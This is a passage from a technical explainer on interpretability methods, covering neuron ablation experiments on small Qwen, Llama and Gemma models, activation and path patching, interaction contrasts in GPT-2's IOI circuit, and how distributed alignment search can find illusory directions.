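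The wrong answer, "Simba", also suggests that the 18 neurons hold content about *The Lion King*, but there is another possible explanation. The riddle takes two steps, and Simba is the answer to the first. When Yavuz gave questions of this kind to three smaller models, with no intervention, their typical mistake was to stop at the intermediate answer. Asked for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set, for instance, a model would say "Denmark". So a model may say "Simba" whenever anything disturbs its second step. Removing the same neurons on a two-step riddle about another film would help to separate these explanations, because neurons specific to *The Lion King* should have little effect there.

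### A large effect without specific content

Yavuz, an engineer at a Turkish software company, set out to measure how much of such a group is necessary, whether other neurons could do the same job, and whether the effect carries over to other questions. Qwen3-32B was too large for the available memory, so Yavuz used smaller models and chose new neurons. The experiments therefore don't test Goodfire's 18 neurons, and Yavuz doesn't claim to refute Goodfire's result.

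In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm". Yavuz measured the logit difference between the two letters, which he calls the margin. He zeroed every neuron in layers 14 and 21, one at a time, and kept the six with the largest effects. He used a gradient-based estimate to choose six more, so that the group wouldn't consist only of neurons that had large effects individually. All the interventions were at the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.

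The resulting group of 12 neurons passed every customary check. Zeroing it lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the group lowered the margin by 24%. Yavuz also measured the effect of all 4,096 subsets of the group on each question. The sum of the single-neuron effects predicted a subset's effect almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.99$), and no pair of neurons interacted by more than the threshold. When Yavuz rephrased the questions, the ranking of the subsets stayed nearly the same (rank correlations between 0.96 and 1.00).

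Then Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with the values they took on other capital questions, and the effect disappeared. Values from questions with the same correct letter changed the margin by 0%, and values from questions with the other correct letter increased it by about 1%. Using the average over other capital questions also had no effect. Whatever these neurons contribute, it doesn't seem to be the answer, either as a city or as a letter.

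The reason is that the neurons' activations barely varied between questions. A typical neuron in the group had an activation of magnitude about 2.53, which differed from its average on the other questions by only 0.12. In the notation above, $\mu$ was about twenty times larger than $d(x)$. If the effect on the margin is proportional to the change in activation, and zero ablation reduces the margin by 27%, then mean ablation should reduce it by about 1%. Zeroing removed a nearly constant signal that the model depends on for all these questions. Measuring how much the activations vary between questions would have given reason to suspect this without any intervention.

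Neuron 692 in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, and it still did after Yavuz swapped the order of the options. Researchers normally count transfer to new questions in a finding's favor, but here it suggests that the neuron doesn't store the answers, because it plays the same role whether the answer is Paris or Stockholm.

Yavuz rightly limits the conclusion to the tested questions. The donors were all capital questions in the same format, so the neurons may well carry something that all of them share, such as the fact that the answer should be a letter. Donors from another task could test that. The 12 neurons would also have looked irrelevant if Yavuz had scored accuracy instead of the margin, because in a pilot of this study no subset lowered the margin by even half, so the model's choice of letter never changed.

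### From Scar to Simba in smaller models

For the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 two-step questions modeled on the riddle, designed so that a wrong answer would also be informative. One asks, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer, or bridge, is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz tested Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. The models got 19 or 20 out of 20 right on the single steps, but only 11 or 12 on the combined questions. Yavuz kept the questions on which a model got both steps and the combination right by at least one logit.

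Yavuz used activation patching rather than removal. He ran the model on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"), recorded the activations of 12 neurons selected for that chain, and wrote them into the run on the full question. A flip means that, after patching, the model gives the bridge a higher logit than the right answer.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
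|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Chains flipped by the 12 selected neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Chains flipped by 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neurons in the smallest subset that flips the answer, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped chains with two disjoint subsets that each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |
| Median fall in the margin on the group's own chain | 152% | 189% | 182% |
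| Median fall in the margin on other chains | 18% | 9% | 11% |

A fall of more than 100% is a flip. The patched models' written answers began with the bridge on 9, 9 and 8 chains, so most of the flips also appear in the text. Not all of these answers are wrong. When asked for the country of the city where the Beatles formed, the patched Qwen model wrote "Liverpool, England", which includes the correct country.

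Patching raised the bridge's logit by a median of 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7. Yavuz also used zero ablation to select a separate group of 12 neurons for each chain. Zeroing those neurons lowered the right answer's logit more, by 5.4, and raised the bridge's less, by 2.7. In Qwen3-1.7B, the bridge's logit typically rose by only 0.5, yet zeroing the Lion King group still changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing neurons can therefore make a model answer with the bridge mainly by lowering the right answer's logit, which fits the idea that "Simba" is a fallback.

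These neurons carry information that varies between questions, unlike those in the first study. In Qwen3-1.7B, replacing the zero-ablation group's activations with values from a different chain lowered the margin by 137%, about as much as zeroing them did (131%).

Yavuz tested whether the patching group carries the bridge in particular by giving the neurons activations from the full question of an unrelated chain, which contain nothing about Simba. The margin still fell by a median of 85% to 92%, depending on the model, or roughly half the effect of the matching patch. The intervals around these medians are wide (2% to 140% for Qwen3-1.7B). Part of the effect is thus ordinary disruption, which any foreign values would cause, and Yavuz doesn't claim that the neurons encode only the bridge. Without this comparison, the whole shift would have seemed to come from copying in Simba.

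#### How many of the twelve are needed?

Flipping the answer takes a few neurons in most chains and only one in some. Yavuz again measured every subset, and on the Lion King chain the smallest one that flips the answer has four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. On that chain, the effect grows smoothly with the number of neurons patched, and it depends a good deal on which ones they are.

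The disjoint subsets are the most direct evidence about whether a set of neurons is the only one that can flip the answer. In 17 of the 28 flipped chains, across the three models, at least two subsets with no neurons in common can each flip it. For those chains, it is correct to say that either subset produces the shift, but not that only that subset can.

Much of this result has a simpler explanation than redundancy of the $\min(1,a+b)$ kind. The effects in this study were again close to additive. A sum of single-neuron effects, scaled down by about a fifth, fitted the subsets with an $R^2$ between 0.84 and 0.90, and few pairs interacted beyond the threshold. Suppose the effects added exactly and all 12 neurons pushed the same way. A subset would flip the answer once its effect exceeded the original margin, so two disjoint subsets could both flip it only if the whole group's effect was more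 than twice the margin. With a total effect that large, the threshold for flipping the answer would produce disjoint solutions even though no neuron was compensating for another.

If that is right, disjoint subsets should be more common where the model was originally less sure of its answer, because a smaller effect is then enough to change it. Yavuz found disjoint subsets in 13 of the 15 flipped chains with an original margin below 4 logits, compared with 4 of the 13 above that cutoff. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results and calls the analysis exploratory. The neurons' combined effect is also somewhat smaller than the sum of their individual effects, so overlap between their contributions probably plays a part too.

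The logits also don't establish what the model will answer. Yavuz used them to identify the disjoint subsets and didn't check what the model writes when each one is patched alone. Yavuz did check four of the four-neuron subsets on the Lion King chain in Qwen3-1.7B. All four produced "Simba", but they shared the same two neurons, so they weren't disjoint.

#### Other phrasings and other chains

The groups transferred well to new phrasings of the same question, where the ranking of the subsets barely changed (rank correlations of 0.97 and 0.98). They transferred poorly to other chains. Yavuz tested this by patching the neurons selected for one chain on the full question of another, with activations from the second chain's own first step, so the patch contained the right bridge. The margin fell by only 9% to 18%.

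This weak transfer shows that the selected neurons are tied to their own chain, as a name like "Lion King neurons" implies, and are not a general-purpose slot in which the model keeps the intermediate answer. If they were such a slot, writing "France" into the Lion King neurons should have disturbed a question about the Eiffel Tower about as much as writing "Simba" into them disturbed the original question, and it mostly didn't. But the experiment covers at most 11 chains per model, and none of the other chains is about the same film, so neurons tied to this one question would give the same results as neurons tied to the film.

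Yavuz's selection method also limits what the subset counts mean, because it favors neurons that have an effect on their own and could miss neurons that matter only in combination, as $a$ and $b$ do in the $\min$ example. The interventions change only the last position, so the experiment could fail to detect a model working out the bridge earlier in the prompt.

### The finest claim that removal supports

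By itself, an ablation with a random control shows that, on the tested prompts, replacing the output of the chosen components with a particular value lowers a readout by a measured amount, while doing the same to random components in the same layers does not. This result can be precise about the location and size of the effect, but it doesn't show what the components represent. It shows how they relate to each other only if the researcher also removes them together and compares the results. The Lion King demonstration supports the claim that removing 18 specific neurons shifts Qwen3-32B's answer to one riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz calls such a result an "existence proof for *a* sufficient intervention". Calling these "the neurons that store the answer" requires other evidence.

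Content-matched replacement can help show what content the neurons carry. A researcher replaces their values with values from donor prompts, which match the original except in the content being tested. If the behavior survives, as it did with the capital questions, there is no sign that the neurons carry that content. If the behavior fails, the neurons carry something that differs between the two sets of prompts, and better-matched donors can narrow down what it is. For Goodfire's group, suitable donors would be riddles of the same form about other films.

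Tigges and colleagues use a more demanding ablation test. They write a description of a neuron, have a model predict the neuron's activations from the description alone, and replace the real activations with the predictions. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron that such a replacement could undo. A vague or mistaken description would restore less, so the score reflects the quality of the description as well as whether the neuron matters.

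Subset tests add a different kind of detail to a claim by showing how many members of a group the effect requires and whether the sufficient subsets overlap. If a neuron belongs to every sufficient subset, the effect requires it, at least among the candidates tested. Yavuz recommends reporting the sizes of the sufficient subsets along with the original margin, because a small margin makes almost any group look replaceable. The number of subsets doubles with each added neuron. Goodfire's 18 neurons have 262,144 subsets, 64 times as many as a group of 12, and testing each one requires running a much larger model. Even a complete search covers only the neurons on the list, so it would miss a backup elsewhere in the network.

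## What does activation patching show about how components work together?

Removing components together shows whether their effects add up, but not how one component changes what another does. Researchers mostly use activation patching to study these interactions.

### Three runs

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To find the components that carry the landmark, a researcher runs the model three times:

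1. *Clean run.* The model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris".
2. *Other run.* The model reads "The Louvre is in", and the researcher saves its activations.
3. *Patched run.* The model reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the one saved from the Louvre run. Every later layer then computes from the altered value.

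The patched logit difference usually falls between the two unpatched ones, and its distance from the clean value measures the component's effect. The researcher repeats the third run for each component of interest.

As with the donor prompts in resampling, the second prompt determines what the experiment can find. Patching from "Il Colosseo è dentro" would pick out the components that track the prompt's language rather than those that process the landmark. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring the effect of a patch with the logit difference, partly because it can detect components that make the right answer less likely.

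### Breaking and restoring

The patched run above is meant to break a behavior, which is called "noising". Researchers also patch in the other direction, which is called "denoising". They run the model on the Louvre prompt, insert activations from the Colosseum run, and see which ones restore "Rome". Noising tests whether a component's clean activation is necessary for the behavior, and denoising tests whether that activation is enough to restore it.

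The two directions can give very different results. Let $Y(r,h)$ be the readout when the model runs on prompt $r$ but one component's output comes from prompt $h$, where each prompt is either clean ($c$) or other ($o$). The breaking effect is $Y(c,c)-Y(c,o)$ and the restoring effect is $Y(o,c)-Y(o,o)$. Suppose the output depends on two components, A and B, and the researcher patches only A.

| How A and B combine | $Y(c,c)$ | $Y(c,o)$ | $Y(o,c)$ | $Y(o,o)$ | Breaking effect | Restoring effect |
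|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed (AND) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Either enough (OR) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Contributions add | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Patching to break a behavior misses redundant components, just as single ablations do, while patching to restore it misses components that depend on each other. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) proves a version of this for whole circuits and notes that most automated search methods rely on breaking, so they can't fully recover OR structures. A circuit with missing branches can still look faithful, since faithfulness requires only one branch of each OR.

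Restoring a component can also make earlier components look unnecessary. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words. Inserting the neuron's clean activation is enough to restore "Prize" because that activation already includes the information the head copied, but the head is still part of the circuit.

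The gap between the two effects is itself a measurement. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$Y(c,c)-Y(c,o)-Y(o,c)+Y(o,o)$$

which Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, identify as an interaction: it measures how far a component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is doing. It is zero when contributions add, 1 for the AND case and −1 for the OR case.

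Patching each head in GPT-2 small on the IOI task gives a different ranking in each direction. The corrupted prompts contain three unrelated names. Inserting the clean output of head 9.9, a Name Mover, into the corrupted run restores 2.575 logits of the difference between the two names, more than any other head. Replacing the same head's output in the clean run removes only 0.294 logits, the twelfth-largest effect. The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Nearly all of them have a restoring effect close to zero, yet all nine rank among the top 26 when their outputs are replaced in the clean run. The claim that head 9.9 contributes most is therefore true only when the effect is measured by restoring clean outputs.

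The results also depend on the choice of prompts. When the other prompt only swapped the names, the two directions ranked GPT-2 small's heads almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.92). With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction shrinks as the two prompts' activations get closer, so a minimal pair can make components look more independent than a larger change would.

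### Path patching

Patching a head changes everything downstream of it. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues used to trace the IOI circuit, lets the change reach only a chosen receiver. Heimersheim and Nanda say that two structures look identical under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's signal and boosts or cancels it. Path patching can distinguish them because only the second has a direct path from A to the output.

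The method can also test a stated hypothesis about which paths matter. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) tested, as a baseline, the hypothesis that paths through two particular heads of a two-layer model were unimportant. Path patching changed the loss on each token by 0.702 on average, far from the zero expected if the hypothesis were correct.

Path patching shows that a route from A to B exists and how much it matters, but not whether B's own contribution stays the same once A has changed. People who use circuits often assume it stays the same.

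### The states that single patches reach

Suppose patching a head moves the logit difference by 0.5. An analyst describing the rest of the circuit will tend to assume that the head contributes 0.5 even when an upstream head has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) ask in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* whether patching one site at a time could ever show this assumption to be wrong. The answer depends on which internal states the experiment reaches, so a researcher can work it out before looking at any readout.

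Suppose head B reads the output of head A. Let the numbers $a$ and $b$ describe the outputs of A and B, with values $a_0$ and $b_0$ on the clean prompt. A hypothesis about the mechanism is then a function of $a$ and $b$ that predicts the logit difference. Suppose also that B always responds linearly to A, with $b=ma+c$.

When the researcher patches A, B recomputes, and the pair of values becomes $(a,\,ma+c)$. When the researcher patches B, A keeps its clean value $a_0$ because it comes earlier in the network, and the pair becomes $(a_0,\,b)$. Every state therefore lies on one of two lines, $b=ma+c$ or $a=a_0$, which cross at the clean state, no matter how many donor prompts the researcher tries.

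For single-site patching to miss a term in the mechanism entirely, the term has to be zero everywhere on both lines. A polynomial that is zero along a whole line must contain the line's equation as a factor. So the term needs the factor $a-a_0$ and the factor $b-ma-c$, and the simplest one that qualifies is

$$g=(a-a_0)(b-ma-c)$$

The term $g$ is an interaction that is nonzero only when A has changed and B has a different value from the one A would have produced. Adding any multiple of $g$ to a hypothesis therefore leaves all its single-site predictions unchanged.

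For example, let $a_0=2$ and $b=0.5a+1$, so $b_0=2$. One hypothesis is that the readout equals $a+b$, and the rival hypothesis is that it equals $a+b+g$.

| Intervention | $a$ | $b$ | $a+b$ | $g$ | $a+b+g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Patch A, B recomputes | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Patch B | 2 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Patch A, hold B at its clean value | 4 | 2 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
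| Patch both | 4 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 13 |

Both hypotheses predict the first three rows, which are all that single-site patching supplies, but their predictions differ when A and B both change. Under the additive hypothesis, moving B from 2 to 5 adds 3 whether or not A has changed. Under the rival hypothesis, it adds 3 while A is clean and 9 once A has changed.

### How much goes unseen

Kadu and colleagues also count how many hypotheses this affects. Suppose the analyst allows any cubic polynomial in $a$ and $b$, which has ten coefficients, for the terms $1, a, b, a^2, ab, b^2, a^3, a^2b, ab^2$ and $b^3$. Along either line, the polynomial reduces to a cubic in one variable with four coefficients, so each line supplies four constraints. The lines share the clean state, so there are seven distinct constraints in total. They leave three dimensions undetermined, or 30% of the class, spanned by $g$,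 $ag$ and $bg$.

With $k$ sites, the class has $\binom{k+3}{3}$ dimensions and single-site patching constrains $3k+1$ of them.

| Sites | Dimensions | Constrained | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 30.0% |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 35 | 13 | 62.9% |
| 5 | 56 | 16 | 71.4% |

The unseen share grows because possible interactions multiply much faster than lines do. A full grid of joint patches with four values per site would constrain every dimension, but five sites would require 1,024 combinations.

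These percentages describe the range of hypotheses an analyst might consider. They don't give the probability that a circuit analysis is wrong, because a network may contain none of the interactions the experiment would miss.

A remedy that takes less work is to "clamp" B by patching A while holding B at its clean value. Clamping replaces the line $b=ma+c$ with the line $b=b_0$, and the simplest term that then goes undetected is $(a-a_0)(b-b_0)$. If clamping replaces ordinary patching, the same number of dimensions go undetected, though they are different ones (provided $m$ isn't zero). If both are used, clamping adds a third line, and only one of the ten cubic dimensions goes undetected.

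These exact results hold only for idealized connections, where B responds exactly as the formula specifies and a single number captures everything relevant about each head's output. Which terms are invisible also depends on the type of connection. If a normalization step carries A's output to B, the simplest invisible term has degree five. If the connection is a softmax, the function that turns attention scores into shares, no polynomial term of any degree is completely invisible. Kadu and colleagues state that the theorems don't establish whether any full transformer has mechanisms that single-site patching can't detect at all.

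### What happens in trained models

In a trained network, B's recomputed values scatter around the line. Because of this scatter, single-site patching provides some information about every interaction, but possibly very little.

Kadu and colleagues analyzed 185 runs in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, across five tasks. Each run involved two attention layers. They summarized each layer's output by how far it pointed toward one answer token and away from the other, and recorded 448 states from single-site patches and 256 from joint patches. They estimated $a_0$, $m$ and $c$ for each run from the single-site states, which gave them $g$ without using any readouts. They then divided the mean square of $g$ over the joint states by its mean square over the single-site states. If two hypotheses differ by a multiple of $g$, a ratio of ten means the average squared gap between their predictions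 is ten times larger under joint patching.

Single-site patching had at least some sensitivity to every cubic hypothesis in all 185 runs, but joint patching was more than ten times as sensitive to the predicted interaction $g$ in 171 of them. Random directions in the space of hypotheses sometimes reach a ratio of ten too, so it is more convincing that $g$ had a higher ratio than 95% of random directions in 180 runs. The simpler term $(a-a_0)(b-b_0)$, which ignores how B responds to A, exceeded ten in 144 runs, so estimating that response helps to locate what single patches constrain poorly.

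These results call for some caution because Kadu and colleagues chose this analysis after inspecting the runs, and many of the runs share prompts. When they grouped the runs by model, task and prompt, every run passed ten in 28 of 38 groups. The comparison also depends on how far the patches push the activations. In an earlier version, the single-site patches went beyond the donor's values while the joint patches stopped at them, and in 105 runs joint patching seemed to constrain some interaction less than single-site patching did. Matching the ranges reduced that to nine runs.

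The visibility ratio measures how well an experiment would detect $g$ if the network used it. It does not show whether the interaction exists, since a network could still combine its components additively in all 185 runs.

### The transport contrast

Finding out whether B's effect carries over takes two more readouts, and they are the last two rows of the example table. Write $Y(u,v)$ for the readout when A outputs $u$ and B outputs $v$, with 0 standing for a head's clean output. The effect of changing B to $v$ is $Y(0,v)-Y(0,0)$ while A is clean, and $Y(u,v)-Y(u,0)$ after A has changed to $u$. Kadu and colleagues call the difference the four-point transport contrast:

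$$T(u,v)=Y(u,v)-Y(u,0)-Y(0,v)+Y(0,0)$$

In the example, the additive hypothesis gives $9-6-7+4=0$, and the rival hypothesis gives $13-4-7+4=6$. Those 6 units are the difference between B's effect after A has moved (9) and before (3). The formula has the same form as the one for the gap between breaking and restoring, but it compares two particular heads instead of one head and the rest of the model.

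The contrast doesn't assume that effects are linear or that one number can summarize a head's output, because the researcher patches whole outputs and measures the result. But it doesn't identify the form of the interaction, since adding $(a-a_0)(b-b_0)$ to the additive hypothesis instead of $g$ would also give 6.

#### S-Inhibition heads and Name Movers

Kadu and colleagues ran this test on the best-known connection in the IOI circuit, with one of the four S-Inhibition heads as A and one of the three Name Movers as B. They used three prompts for each of the twelve pairs, and 31 of the 36 combinations of pair and prompt passed their screening. For each one, they measured the contrast at 256 joint states and compared its typical size (the root mean square) with the Name Mover's typical effect, which was about a third of a logit.

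Changing an S-Inhibition head shifted the Name Mover's effect by a median of 2.62% of its typical size. The simple additive reading therefore largely held here, and an analyst who measured the Name Mover alone and reused the number after changing an S-Inhibition head would usually have been nearly right. The error could be larger in individual states. The largest shift within a combination was typically 17.4% of the effect, and the largest anywhere was about 0.30 logits.

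Nobody could have worked this out from the single-site data. Kadu and colleagues fitted a cubic model to those data and used it to predict the contrasts. Its median error was 7.45 logits, compared with an error of 0.010 from guessing zero every time.

#### How far the result goes

A preregistered replication used 24 new prompts from eight other IOI templates. In all eight, the contrast stayed below both registered limits, which were 0.10 logits and 1% of the Name Mover's full range over the tested replacements. Kadu and colleagues chose these limits after seeing the first results, and neither is very strict. The 0.10-logit limit is more than ten times the original median. In the first experiment, the full range was about 6.5 times the typical effect, so the 1% limit corresponds to about 6.5% of the typical effect. If that ratio also held on the new prompts, the template medians were between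 3.4% and 5.7% of the typical effect, slightly above the original 2.62% but still small.

In the replication, Kadu and colleagues also tested whether S-Inhibition heads interact with Name Movers more than unrelated heads do, using four early heads with no claimed role in the task as controls. This comparison is unresolved because most of the contrasts for the control heads were too small to distinguish reliably from rounding noise. Only 111 of 268 exceeded ten times the noise level, compared with 281 of 281 for the published pairs. Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the control heads are in layers 0 to 3 and the S-Inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8. The registered plan required every criterion to pass, so Kadu and colleagues label the whole result of the replication exploratory. It also covers only GPT-2 small.

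The most important limit for the circuit is that the experiment holds the Name Mover's output fixed. S-Inhibition heads work by changing the Name Movers' attention, and fixing the output removes that influence by design. The experiment shows that the later layers combine a given S-Inhibition output and a given Name Mover output almost additively, but the S-Inhibition head could still strongly influence the Name Mover. The Name Mover's effect carries over for a particular fixed output, but it may not when that output can change in response to the S-Inhibition head.

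### When the other heads respond

Large interactions appear in the same circuit when later heads are allowed to recompute. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with their values on prompts with three unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by 3.68. Replacing only the 26 heads in the circuit lowered it by more, 4.75. This is because replacing the heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit's heads had already been replaced. The effect of the outside heads depends on the state of the circuit, so no single number can describe their contribution.

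Patching heads in pairs can attribute such effects to particular relations between heads, which a list of single-head effects does not show. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that every S-Inhibition head loses some of its effect when any of the nine heads that detect the repeated name is disabled. This fits a chain in which the detecting heads supply the S-Inhibition heads. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) supports this with a different method, mean ablation of ten heads. The strongest cooperation it reports is between an S-Inhibition head and an Induction head, which is one of the heads that detect the repetition. Without S-Inhibition head 8.6, the two Negative Name Movers harm the right answer about half as much.

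Backup heads are defined by how they respond when other heads are removed. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main Name Movers, and the model's preference for the right name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits. Removing the eight Backup Name Movers as well did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from the separate effects. To check that the backups were compensating, Gong and colleagues removed the main heads again but froze the backups at their normal outputs. This lowered the preference by a further 0.57 logits, which is direct evidence that the backups respond to the loss and that their response supports the answer.

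Gong and colleagues look for backup heads that are dormant in the intact model by measuring each head's ablation effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed. They then rank heads by how much the effect grows. A randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed and not only on how much damage the removal causes.

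The label "backup" may be too coarse. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by applying a cutoff to their direct effect after removing the main Name Movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight (heads 9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) have about the same effect with or without the main Name Movers, so they behave more like additional Name Movers than backups. Head 10.2 fits the label better, since its effect grows from 0.05 to 0.31 logits when the main Name Movers are removed. Head 11.2 switches from hurting the answer to helping it.

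How much interaction a description needs therefore varies from one behavior to another, and *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) gives a procedure for deciding how much to include. The researcher fits an additive model to some interventions, tests it on combinations left out of the fit, and adds interaction terms only if the errors are larger than noise and the extra terms reliably reduce them. The additive model wasn't enough for IOI in GPT-2 small. Of the three interactions between groups of heads that Erramilli tested, the one between Name Movers and Negative Name Movers improved predictions the most. For a set of interventions on refusal in Qwen-2.5-7B, an additive model with a simple correction for scale explained 98.3% of the variance in the held-out responses, and adding terms for pairs of components didn't detectably improve the predictions.

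## Can patching show that one direction carries one piece of information?

The patches in the last section swapped a head's whole output, so they moved everything the output carried at once. The fourth claim on the IOI ladder was that the S-Inhibition heads pass on mainly the position of the repeated name. A finer claim would name the direction that encodes this position. One direction could be enough, because the repeated name can only come first or second in the opening clause.

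Testing this means patching one direction and leaving the rest alone. Let $v$ be a direction of length 1, and let $a_A$ and $a_B$ be the activations at the same site on prompts A and B. The amount of $v$ in each is the dot product, $p_A = v\cdot a_A$ and $p_B = v\cdot a_B$. The researcher runs the model on B and changes the activation to

$$a_B' = a_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v$$

Everything at right angles to $v$ keeps its value from B. The same method works for a subspace, where several directions are patched together.

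### Searching for the direction

Nobody knows in advance which direction to try. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced, finds one by gradient descent, the same method that trains networks. It works roughly as follows:

1. Write down an algorithm with an intermediate variable, such as the order of the names.
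2. Choose a site in the network and the number of dimensions the variable may occupy.
3. Rotate the site's activations, swap that many of the rotated coordinates for their values on another prompt, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Compare the result with the algorithm's output after the same swap, and adjust the rotation to reduce the mismatch. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Compute the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new prompts.

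*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes distributed alignment search (DAS) as activation patching in a transformed basis. The coordinates that belong to no variable make up the "behavioral null-space". A later version of DAS, Boundless DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions the variable needs.

The training objective in distributed alignment search (DAS) depends only on outputs, so the search accepts any direction whose patch gives the right answer, whether or not the network normally uses that direction. Even a perfect score may not show what information a direction carries. In the original work, DAS found a perfect alignment for a variable recording whether one word entails another, but the matching representation could be split into parts that encoded the identities of the words.

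### A patch that takes another route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a direction the network doesn't use can pass the test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives a version with three coordinates. The activations $(h_1,h_2,h_3)$ are $(2,0,1)$ on prompt A and $(0,0,0)$ on prompt B. The output is $h_2+h_3$, so it is 1 on A and 0 on B.

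Coordinate 1 differs between the prompts, but no later computation uses it, so it is causally disconnected. Changing coordinate 2 would change the output, but it is 0 on both prompts, so it is dormant. Coordinate 3 causes the difference in output between the prompts.

Suppose we now patch from A into B along $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The amount of $v$ is $\sqrt2$ on A and 0 on B, so the patch adds $\sqrt2\,v=(1,1,0)$.

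| What the patch takes from A | Activations in the run on B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| The amount of $v$ | (1, 1, 0) | 1 |
| Coordinate 1 | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinate 2 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinates 1 and 2 | (2, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Coordinate 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 1 |

Patching along $v$ gives exactly the output the hypothesis predicts, and coordinate 3 never changes. The patch takes the difference between the prompts in coordinate 1 and writes half of it into coordinate 2, which is zero for both prompts without the patch. The new value in coordinate 2 then changes the output.

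The larger patch of coordinates 1 and 2 reveals this. It copies A's amount of $v$ along with everything else in that plane, yet the output stays at 0. If $v$ naturally carried the information, also copying the rest of A's activation in that plane should not normally remove the effect.

### The same thing in GPT-2 small

MLP layers have many dimensions that allow this. Each one in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the MLP in layer 8 and, for comparison, on the residual stream just after that layer. This MLP sits between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little to the task. The paired prompts differed only in the order of the names.

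The percentages below are the average share of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value above 100% means that, on average, the model gives the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

| What the patch swaps | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
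| The disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

In the MLP, one direction removes nearly half of the logit difference, while swapping all 3,072 neurons slightly increases it. Most of the effect also goes away once the direction loses the part that cannot influence anything. That is the pattern from the three-coordinate example, though less clean, since 13.5% survives. The residual-stream direction does well on every row. (No direction in the residual stream is invisible to all later components, so there Makelov and colleagues counted as disconnected whatever the three Name Movers' queries ignore.)

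Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result, because the test prompts had different names, places, objects and templates from the training prompts. The limit to one dimension doesn't explain it either, because 100-dimensional subspaces behaved much the same way. The strongest evidence against crediting the layer is that Makelov and colleagues still found a direction, with an even larger effect, after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices.

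They expect the problem to be common. Suppose an early component sends a signal to a late one through the residual stream, and an MLP between them has no part in the task. The MLP reads the stream, so some direction among its neurons will track the signal. It also writes to the stream, so another direction can imitate the signal. The sum of these two directions passes the patching test.

This may also explain why ROME, a method for changing a single fact in a model, works even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues found in 2023. ROME adds a simple correction to one MLP's output weights. Makelov and colleagues found that in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on one direction. When they removed the disconnected part, the intervention's success score fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success. So a successful edit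 is poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

### Is it an illusion?

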